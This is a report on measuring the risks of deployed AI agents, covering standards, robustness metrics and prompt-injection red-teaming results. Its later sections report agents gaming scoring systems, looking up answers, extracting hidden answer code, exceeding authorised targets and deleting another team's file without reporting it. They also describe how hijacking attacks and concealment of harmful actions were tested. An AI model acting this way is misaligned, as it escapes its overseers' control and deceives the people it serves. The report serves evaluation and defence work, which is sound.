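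Research on risk modelling has a similar focus. Jackson and colleagues limit their agenda to catastrophic misuse, such as AI-enabled cyber or biological attacks, and some forms of loss of control. They suggest that some of their questions about method may apply to other risks, but a model of how AI might help someone build a biological weapon would need major changes to predict billing errors.

### Standards and official guidance

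The main American effort on standards for AI agents is still at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments on agent security. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) followed in February. It aims to support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols that let agents work together, and fund research on agent identity and security evaluations. NIST also intends the evaluations to help consumers compare products.

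The guidelines are voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury expects them to cover testing and assurance, among other areas, and notes that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement and what supervisors expect of banks and other regulated firms. If NIST produces a voluntary method, it could therefore become a practical requirement for many deployers.

In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* wide agreement among commenters that agents pose new security threats and that worries about these threats are holding back adoption. Commenters also agreed that existing cybersecurity practices are still relevant but need to be adapted. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* adds that the most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to extend NIST's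 existing frameworks rather than create a separate one for agents. The lack of a dedicated standard is therefore partly what industry asked for, though companies that have already invested in NIST's frameworks have an obvious interest in keeping them.

NIST has since published material on several related problems. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a series on how to identify agents and control what they may access. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, open for comment until December 18. NIST describes it as a common language to inform later guides on assessing and managing security. A shared vocabulary is useful groundwork, but deployers still have to find the probabilities elsewhere.

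Guidance on incidents is more practical. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices covering preparation, monitoring, evidence, shutdown, recovery and reporting. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's current term for AI in general.) The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers. They concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. Following them would help a firm notice and contain such an incident, and the firm could later use the evidence it kept to calculate incident frequencies for a risk estimate.

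The broadest official advice for deployers is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), written jointly with agencies from Australia, New Zealand, the UK and the US. It tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and how it would affect their operations, and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and considering whether a repetitive task is needed.

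This is sensible advice for a firm without a reliable assessment, but the firm still needs one, because a task's risk depends on the deployment as well as the type of work.

### The market for outside assurance

A firm that can't assess its own agent might hire someone else to do it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. These figures cover services for all kinds of AI, and independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

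The roadmap calls the quality of what these companies sell "currently unclear". Technical standards are still developing, and no existing certificate of competence in AI assurance comes from an organisation accredited by the UK's national accreditation service. Assurance firms also struggle to hire people who combine technical, legal and governance skills. According to a World Privacy Forum report cited in the roadmap, as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm.

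The government considered certifying assurance methods and accrediting the firms that use them, but judged the market too immature for either. It worried that a certificate could imply agreement on good practice where none exists. It chose to start with a code of ethics and a skills framework for a future profession, and announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. For now, buyers have few ways to tell a careful assessment of an agent from a poor one, so careful assessors find it harder to charge more.

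### Which explanations the evidence supports

Split responsibility is the explanation with the broadest support. Besides the 15 IBM developers who described limited ownership of risks, six spoke of conflicting priorities between teams. One of them depended on another team's tool, which had a security weakness that was "not a priority" for its owners. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar division between companies. With HubSpot's Breeze agents, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot the platform, and the customer the settings and permissions. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. Often no single party has all the information needed for a full assessment. That would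 make a tool harder to build, although none of these sources shows that it stopped anyone from building one.

The evidence that technical difficulty explains the shortage is strong, but only for some agents. As the first section noted, conventional risk assessment needs a full list of what an activity involves, and no such list exists for a broad-purpose agent. Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in ways that hide the error. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), a submission from an industry body, also describes agents as challenging to evaluate. Yet technical difficulty can't explain why none of the six tools has a known record of predicting errors that are easy to count, such as wrong deletions.

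Missing data is an obstacle, but much of it exists and is withheld, or could be collected. British assurance firms report that customers hold back information, and the roadmap suggests confidentiality, commercial priorities and ignorance of the risks as reasons. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they studied gave users detailed records of the agent's actions. Another 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached their limit. A firm using one of the 10 agents with detailed records could start counting errors now, but a firm using one of the other 12 might have to build its own logging first.

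The newness of agents is clearly part of the reason. Of the 30 agents in the index, 24 first appeared or received major agent features in 2024 or 2025, which has left little time to compare forecasts with results. Nine IBM developers described the field as too new for established practices or expertise, and one complained of a lack of senior colleagues who had built agents before. If newness were the main cause, the shortage should ease as people gain experience. Staufer and colleagues doubt that fragmented accountability and the gaps in safety disclosure will resolve on their own, a prediction that a later edition of the index could test.

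The idea that weak demand explains the shortage of tools is still mostly conjecture. It gets some support from the IBM developers who put other business goals ahead of risk work and from the companies that asked NIST not to create a separate framework. But commenters also told NIST that security worries were slowing adoption of agents, which suggests that a trustworthy assessment would have buyers. Neither the interviews nor the market figures show whether a firm would pay for an estimate of the yearly losses from its own agent, or delay a launch because of one.

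## Robustness tests and what their numbers mean

A firm that can't buy a trustworthy assessment of its agent can still run its own tests. A common one is a robustness test, in which the firm runs the agent on a set of tasks, changes the conditions, and measures how much worse it does. The second claim, that the numbers on agent safety mostly describe unusual conditions, is about tests like this. To judge that claim, readers need to know how testers calculate a robustness score and what else they measure.

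### How a robustness test works

Suppose a tester has 50 requests for the database agent and knows the correct result of each. Under normal conditions, the agent handles 40 of them correctly, a success rate of 80%. The tester then changes one thing, such as the order in which the database returns its columns, and runs the same 50 requests again. This time the agent gets 38 right, or 76%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a robustness score of 0.95.

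Rabanser and colleagues, who presented their study at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, apply this calculation to three kinds of change:

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

R_env = min(Acc_env / Acc₀, 1)

R_prompt = min(Acc_prompt / Acc₀, 1)

Acc₀ is the success rate under normal conditions. The other three are the success rates when tools break down, when data formats and tool interfaces change, and when users word their requests differently. An agent that does better under the changed conditions still scores 1, the maximum.

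Dividing by the normal success rate keeps robustness separate from ability, so a less capable agent can score higher than a more capable one. An agent that succeeds on 40% of its tasks under both normal and changed conditions scores a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.95 for the database agent. Yet under the changed conditions it fails 60% of its tasks, while the database agent fails only 24%.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on professional tasks from banking, consulting and law, then repeated the tasks with missing, irrelevant or incorrect information. Kimi-K3's average score fell from 40 to 39, while Claude Opus 5's fell from 81 to 68.2. Kimi-K3 was the most robust of the ten by the ratio of the second score to the first, but Claude Opus 5 scored far higher even with the faulty information. Anyone choosing between agents should therefore ask for both scores as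 well as the ratio.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used a set of 165 questions from the first, GAIA. Each question has a short correct answer, but finding it can require browsing the web, reading files or running code. In the second, τ-bench ("tau-bench"), the agent works in customer service for an airline, while another language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if the booking database ends up exactly as it should. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks.

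The agents attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers turned off the random sampling that normally varies a model's output where they could. Results still differed between runs because factors such as rounding and server load can change what a model produces.

For the prompt test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One question about the population of Paris became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is", followed by a request for the latest census. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve every detail, but if a paraphrase lost one, the resulting failure would count against the agent.

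The environment test changed formats and names without changing the information. For example, a flight time of "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM", and the field that held it might be renamed.

For the fault test, each tool call had a probability of 0.2 of triggering a fault, most often a timeout, a server error or a message that the agent had made too many requests. This sounds harsh, but according to the paper's pseudocode, the testing software first retries the call itself, up to three times. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the probability that a fault reaches the agent is:

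0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

An agent would therefore see a fault in only about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it would have roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing any fault. A high score on this test partly reflects how well the testing software recovers, and is weaker evidence about the agent.

### Consistency, confidence and broken rules

Outcome consistency, one of the study's nine other measures, uses the five identical runs to check whether an agent gets the same result each time:

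C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on task t. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, p̂ₜ is 0.8 and its consistency on that task is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes out of five give 0.04. Consistency is 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or in none, because an agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent.

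Rewarding reliable failure can make sense because predictable failures are easier to manage. If the database agent always fails on joint accounts and never on anything else, the firm can send joint accounts to a person. If it fails on a different fifth of its requests every day, someone has to check every request. But the score is imprecise with so few runs. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 over five runs, although its true consistency is zero.

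Three more measures track whether the agent takes similar actions in each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its use of time and money varies.

To measure confidence, the researchers asked each agent after a task how sure it was of its result, on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with the results in several ways, including a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability forecasts:

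P_brier = 1 − (1/T) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The agent's confidence in task i is cᵢ, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Two agents might each succeed on seven tasks out of ten. If one reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its success rate, but its confidence doesn't show which three tasks it failed. It scores 0.79. If the other reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures, it scores 0.97. A firm could use the second agent's confidence to decide which results to check.

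The safety measures depend on rules, such as verifying a customer's identity and refunding the correct amount. GPT-4o read the record of each run, looked for violations and rated their severity. The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are on average:

R_saf = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

### What the study found

Most models scored close to the maximum when the tests introduced faults or changed the environment. This ceiling effect means that these tests can't separate good agents from better ones. Rewording the requests caused more trouble. Most of the leading models coped well with it on the airline tasks, but several scored markedly lower on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's systems allow only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On the open web, a slightly different reading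 can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt the same task. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but on the airline tasks only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that were even modestly useful for separating successes from failures. A firm that had staff check only the low-confidence cases would have gained little with most of these agents.

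The most recent leading models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe violations were rare. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, rose only slightly over the two years of releases, even though the models became much more accurate. The improvement in reliability was moderate on the airline tasks and very small on GAIA.

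These results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single software set-up. The same model could score differently with other software around it, so a firm's own agent may not match the published scores for the model it uses.

### Two agents with the same safety score

Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in safety as a separate warning instead of averaging it into the overall score, for the reason given in the first section. Suppose an agent scores 0.90 on each of the other three dimensions, and its safety score falls from 1.00 to 0.99 because it has begun to do something disastrous in one task out of 100. If safety were averaged in as a fourth equal part, the overall score would drop only from 0.925 to 0.9225, a change that would be easy to miss.

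The safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it is itself an average:

| | Tasks with a violation | Average severity | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Agent B | 10% | 0.1 | 0.99 |

Over 40,000 tasks a year, agent A would commit 400 violations of the worst kind, and agent B would commit 4,000 trivial ones. A firm might tolerate B but shut A down. The study reports the two parts of the score separately, so a careful reader can tell such agents apart, but not from the 0.99 alone.

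The severity of 0.1 is only illustrative, because the study's scale has three weights: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. With these weights, an agent that committed a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks would tie with agent A. The worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, whereas in the first section's illustrative table for the database assistant, the largest loss was 10,000 times the smallest.

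The labels can also mislead. GPT-4o first rated each error from 0 to 10, using instructions that described scores of 6 to 8 as "high" and gave the exposure of personal data as an example. The researchers then converted these ratings into weights, counting those above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, so leaking a customer's personal data would typically count half as much as the worst violations. A hospital or a bank would probably want to set its own weights.

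### When the answer key is wrong

All of these measures depend on the benchmark's answers being correct. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24, such as incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions.

Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set of tasks with results on the 26 verified tasks. On the verified tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the agents, and predictability and safety improved for almost all of them. Calibration improved most noticeably. This makes sense because an agent that confidently solves a task will look overconfident if its answer is marked wrong due to an error in the answer key. Some of the overconfidence measured on the original benchmark therefore came from errors in the benchmark itself.

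Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, and the formulas help explain this. For example, an agent might always be marked wrong on the 24 faulty tasks, but get 20 of the other 26 right under normal conditions and 18 right when a tool changes. Its success rate then falls from 40% to 36% on the full set, and from 77% to 69% on the verified tasks. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.9 in both cases, because the faulty tasks add no successes under either condition. They would also raise the agent's consistency score, since it gets the same result on them every time. A robustness score can therefore look reasonable when almost half of the answer key is wrong.

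### Harder tests and lower scores

Several other studies from 2026 indicate that the tests were too easy, so the ceiling effect may not mean that robustness is a solved problem, even for faults and changes of format.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) made simulated services fail on up to 60% of calls. As the fault rate rose from zero to 60%, the share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share they completed all three times fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best of the three models in the main comparison, yet at the highest fault rate it completed only 56.5% of tasks on all three attempts. This inconsistency may not matter much to someone who can rerun a failed task, but it will matter to a customer whose refund depends on a single attempt.

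Xu and colleagues went beyond faults and formats by changing the information agents work from. They altered the user's request, the written procedures, the notes carried over from earlier work or the descriptions of the tools, one at a time. For each, they removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error, making 12 kinds of disturbance. Every model got worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell by 21.8% on the benchmark of professional tasks and by 26.4% on Toolathlon, a set of long tasks in ordinary software. The overall decline is clear, but small differences between models mean little because each model attempted only 25 undisturbed tasks per benchmark.

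They also examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a disturbed task after succeeding on the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept an incorrect value and use it in later work. In a separate analysis of another model, Hunyuan-3-High, making a tool's description false reduced the success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool reduced it by only about five. An agent can keep using a misdescribed tool without getting an error message, but a missing tool is hard to overlook.

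*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models as agents that had to choose a tool, fill in its inputs and interpret the result. The models succeeded on 97.9% of the undisturbed tasks, but their overall scores under disturbance ranged from 66.4% to 76.6%. They succeeded 91.8% of the time when tools were renamed or vaguely described, but only 45.5% of the time when a tool returned damaged or incomplete results.

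For the hardest type of damaged task, in which part of the returned evidence was missing, a human annotator checked 60 examples to see whether the answer could still be recovered. It could be, at least partly, in all 20 of the mildly damaged examples but in only seven of the 20 most heavily damaged ones. A low score on the heavily damaged tasks may therefore only mean that they were impossible to solve. The results for mild damage are more revealing, and there the seven models between them solved only 23 of 48 tasks.

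It can also be unclear what an agent did wrong. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted false information in 1,191 runs of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. In one type of fault, the agent asks the system to change a flight, and the system reports success without changing the booking. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, that statement is false, but the agent may have ignored evidence to the contrary or may never have checked the booking again.

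In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs, and only afterwards in the other 27. A simple count of failures would not separate the two groups, although they need different fixes. In the 17 runs, the agent needed to pay more attention to what it had already read, while in the 27 it needed to check the booking earlier.

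### From a robustness score to a risk estimate

As the first section noted, estimating risk from a robustness score also requires knowing how often the tested condition occurs and how much harm each failure does. The frequency can make a large difference. The database agent's success rate drops by four percentage points when the columns change order. If it handles 40,000 requests a year and the order changes in 1% of them, the weakness causes 16 extra failures. If the order changes in half of them, it causes 800, although the robustness score is 0.95 in both cases.

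In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Calculating it requires an operational profile, which describes the demands the system will face and how often it will face them. Rabanser and colleagues don't use this definition, partly because a general agent faces no fixed set of demands. That is a good reason to leave frequencies out of a comparison of 15 general models, but a weaker one for a single deployment, where a firm can count how often columns change or tools time out.

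Failures also differ in severity. The changed columns might cause the agent to give up, leaving a member of staff to finish the job, or to delete the wrong customer, which could do much more harm, but each case counts as one failed task. The robustness score also leaves out how much text the agent processes when it succeeds, which matters to a firm that pays by the amount of text. Xu and colleagues found that Hunyuan-3-High processed 73% more text on average for the disturbed tasks it completed than for undisturbed ones. The median hardly changed, so most runs used about as much text as before and a few used far more.

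A robustness test covers only the conditions its designers thought of. Rabanser and colleagues note that their tests did not include database migrations, new versions of a service or changing document layouts, all of which are routine in business software. Testing one disturbance at a time can also make an agent look more robust than it is, because several can occur at once. When Zheng and colleagues combined two medium disturbances, the average success rate was 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the more harmful of the two alone.

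A firm also cannot safely rely on results from a different kind of work. Incorrect procedures did the most damage on the professional tasks, while missing information in the user's request did the most on Toolathlon. The ten models' rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated.

### Are the numbers confined to robustness?

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 agent safety benchmarks published up to March 2026 and found none that mainly targeted robustness. The benchmarks measured such things as whether an agent carries out harmful requests, misuses its tools, leaks private data or breaks rules to reach a goal. The review calls robustness "effectively unbenchmarked", which contradicts the claim that quantitative safety diligence is mostly about robustness.

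The number of benchmarks that test robustness depends on the definition. The review puts resistance to planted instructions in its own category, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* counts resistance to attacks as part of robustness. Under the broader definition, 13 of the 40 benchmarks would probably qualify because they hide malicious content in the agent's surroundings.

Outside safety research, the most common number is the plain success rate. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, finds that most public leaderboards rank agents by a single score of this kind. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used a language model to analyse more than 1,300 benchmark papers and found that 77.6% reported neither cost nor fairness. They left robustness out of their criteria because papers defined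 it in too many ways. Two scores labelled "robustness" may therefore measure very different things.

A success rate can hide good behaviour. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that benchmarks record a model's refusal as a failure. An agent that stopped to avoid doing harm would get the same mark as one that tried and failed. Many safety benchmarks have the reverse problem. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues reviewed, 24 measured only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused everything could look perfectly safe.

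Researchers have broader measures, including the twelve from Rabanser and colleagues. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also recommends tracking how often an agent violates its constraints and how complete a record it leaves of its actions. But more measures do not guarantee a clearer answer. When Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks, the rankings showed almost no agreement, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. A model that did well on one benchmark could easily do badly on another.

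The part of the claim about unusual conditions is better supported. Of the 40 safety benchmarks, 34 place the agent in an isolated test environment and only one uses live systems. Researchers chose or invented the tasks, and no benchmark can reproduce the mix of requests that a particular firm receives. So although the benchmarks cover many kinds of behaviour, their scores, like robustness scores, don't show how often that behaviour would occur in a given deployment.

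### The case for testing robustness anyway

A robustness score supplies only part of a risk estimate, but that part is hard to get any other way. To calculate the 16 or 800 extra failures in the example, a firm needs to know how often the columns change and how much worse the agent does when they change. The firm can get the first figure from logs and the second from a test before launch, when mistakes do no harm.

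Robustness tests are also cheap once a firm has a set of test tasks. The main expense is writing realistic tasks with known answers, which the IBM developers in the previous section struggled to obtain from clients. Rewording a request or renaming a field leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the firm can reuse the same tasks. Running each of 50 tasks five times normally, five times with paraphrases, once with a fault and once with a format change takes 600 runs. Software can mark most of them if the result is something like a change to a database. The running costs depend on the agent, but for short tasks they should be small compared with the cost of preparing the tasks.

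The reason to test is stronger for conditions that are certain to arise eventually. Services go down, software suppliers rename fields, and customers make typing errors. If an agent deletes the wrong record when a field is renamed, the firm can decide that this needs fixing without knowing exactly how often it will happen.

Failures caused by unfamiliar tool names may be simple to fix. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini completed only 21 of 30 tasks when the tools had unfamiliar names, usually because it chose the wrong tool. When they added plain alternative names next to the unfamiliar ones, it completed all 30. On another 30 tasks, with unclear user requests, they told the model to reason step by step about the inputs for its tools. It completed 21 tasks both with and without this instruction, because most of the input errors came from choosing the wrong tool.

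## Tests with attackers and simulated settings

Tool timeouts happen about as often whether an agent handles them well or badly, but attackers adapt to an agent's weaknesses. They look for the requests it handles worst, try again after a failure, and change their approach when a developer fixes a weakness. A fixed set of attacks therefore starts to go out of date as soon as developers train models to resist it, and a good score may only show that a model resists old attacks.

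### Agent hijacking

Agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, is prompt injection through material the agent comes across in its work, such as an email, a file or a web page. Agents are vulnerable because the model usually receives its developer's instructions and the outside material in one input, without a clear boundary between them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, measured how much the choice of attack affects the result. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes experiments in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated tools for office work, travel, Slack and banking. In each scenario, the agent comes across data containing an attack while working on a legitimate task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

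The agent ran on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team had not used to develop them.

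Because the team set some tasks aside, the 81% can't simply reflect attacks that fitted a few particular tasks. Both measurements used the same model, so the 11% depended on the old attacks as much as on the agent. Neither figure applies to a current model. The gap between them still matters, although it comes from a single model.

CAISI also looked separately at five things an attacker might want the agent to do, ranging from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing and deleting the user's files and then demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rates differed widely. Attackers seldom got the agent to steal the files but often got it to run a malicious program, which can make many other attacks possible. These differences aren't visible in the average, in which the innocuous email counts as much as the ransom demand.

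### A competition against 13 models

A few specialists working for a few days may miss attacks that a crowd would find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models for a share of $40,000. The security company Gray Swan hosted the competition, and AISI and several AI developers sponsored it. The paper's many authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputations would not influence which ones people attacked.

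In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools for work such as shopping, healthcare or finance, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide this from the user. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

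Most scenarios used two checks to decide whether an attack had worked. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, with a pass mark of 7. The organisers chose the pass mark from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data, so the program's results are easier to trust than the language model's.

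After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a rate of 3.2%. But participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. They submitted 67,634, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The results for single models depend just as much on what one counts:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
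| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate when researchers reran attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

The middle row leaves out four scenarios from a preliminary round. Claude Opus 4.5 does better on every row, so the comparison between the two models is fairly secure, but the absolute figures are much less so. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier, larger competition with the same pattern. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and a little over 3% succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from the data, and attacks in it succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

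Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages few real attackers would have. However, the requirement to hide the attack lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but also met the other criteria in only roughly half of those, for a success rate of 8.5%. A payment to a criminal costs the same whether or not the agent mentions it, so for a firm worried about payments the relevant figure is nearer 16%.

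In the competition, models' scores on a hard science test had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with their resistance to attack, so choosing the most capable model does not remove the need to test its security. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the reverse. Testers who reuse attacks developed against a less robust model may therefore greatly overestimate the security of a more robust one.

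### What an attack success rate leaves out

An attack success rate is a conditional probability. It is the chance that an attack works, given that someone with a certain amount of skill, knowledge and time makes it and that it reaches the agent. To estimate a yearly loss, a firm needs three more numbers for each thing an attacker might want:

yearly loss = A × p × (1 − d) × L

Here A is the number of attacks that reach the agent in a year, p is the attack success rate, d is the share of successful attacks that staff or other software stop before they do harm, and L is the loss from each successful attack that isn't stopped. Suppose 200 planted instructions a year reach the research assistant from the first section, each aimed at customer data. If 0.5% succeed, a filter on outgoing messages stops half of those, and a leak costs €50,000, the expected loss is 200 × 0.005 × 0.5 × €50,000 = €25,000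 a year. It would rise to €425,000 if the success rate were 8.5%, or to €625,000 if the rate stayed at 0.5% but there were 5,000 attacks. No test of the agent would reveal an increase in the number of attacks, because that happens outside the agent.

The numbers also affect one another. An agent that can make payments attracts more attackers, and more skilled ones, than an agent that recommends museums, even if both run on the same model. If attacks rarely work, some attackers will move on to easier targets. A firm's earlier logs therefore provide a poor estimate of A after the firm gives its agent new permissions. The logs will also miss some attacks if the agent conceals them.

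Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, though. When CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts with a 57% chance each would have made success practically certain. Some attacks evidently keep failing however often they are repeated, so the formula can badly overstate the danger from an attacker who never tries anything new.

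Attack tests therefore support the part of the second claim about unusual conditions, but a firm can't safely learn p by waiting for real attackers.

### Simulated tools and harmful requests

An agent that can transfer money or delete files needs to be tested in a setting where its actions can't cause real harm. ToolEmu, from 2023, used a language model to simulate the tools, so testers could try an agent on many services without building any of them. AgentHarm covered direct misuse, in which the user asks for something harmful and no third party is involved.

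Later tests extend both ideas. As Dziemian and colleagues describe them, OS-Harm tests agents that operate a computer, while Agent-SafetyBench tests for various kinds of unsafe behaviour in interactive environments. In their own competition, a language model simulated some tools, while others returned prepared responses. A simulated tool can respond to almost anything the agent tries, but it may return something that no real service would. Prepared responses are consistent but cover only the actions that the designers foresaw.

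Some of the newest tests involve no attacker or malicious user. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which started in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly or crosses a boundary to reach its goal. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it. This is very close to what could go wrong with the database agent, and a test with attackers would not reveal it.

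Two tests of similar behaviour can lead to opposite conclusions about a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In September, however, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true because the scenarios differ. But a buyer who saw only OpenAI's result would conclude that the newer model keeps to its limits, when AISI's simulations show that it sometimes exceeds them.

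Scores also depend on the grader. A program can reliably check whether a file still exists, but it usually takes a language model or a person to decide whether an agent misled its user. NVIDIA's team checked its judge against human reviewers, and AISI has published a statistical method for assessing such judges. Even a grader that correctly recognizes a right answer can give credit when the agent got it in an unintended way. CAISI read the records of its own tests and found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a cybersecurity challenge by looking up the answer online.

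The evaluation group METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR was trying to measure how long a software task the model could complete, and the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating.

### A cyber range that fell at its first use

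In a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, the agent is the intruder rather than the victim, as it is in a hijacking test. Testers see how far it gets without human help. This measures a model's capability to attack when told to, which matters if a criminal uses the model or if an agent exceeds its instructions.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from December 1, reports on the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. In AISI's earlier ranges the designers had left a weak route for models to find, but here they planted none. These were the results, with the medians that Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives for successful runs:

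| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

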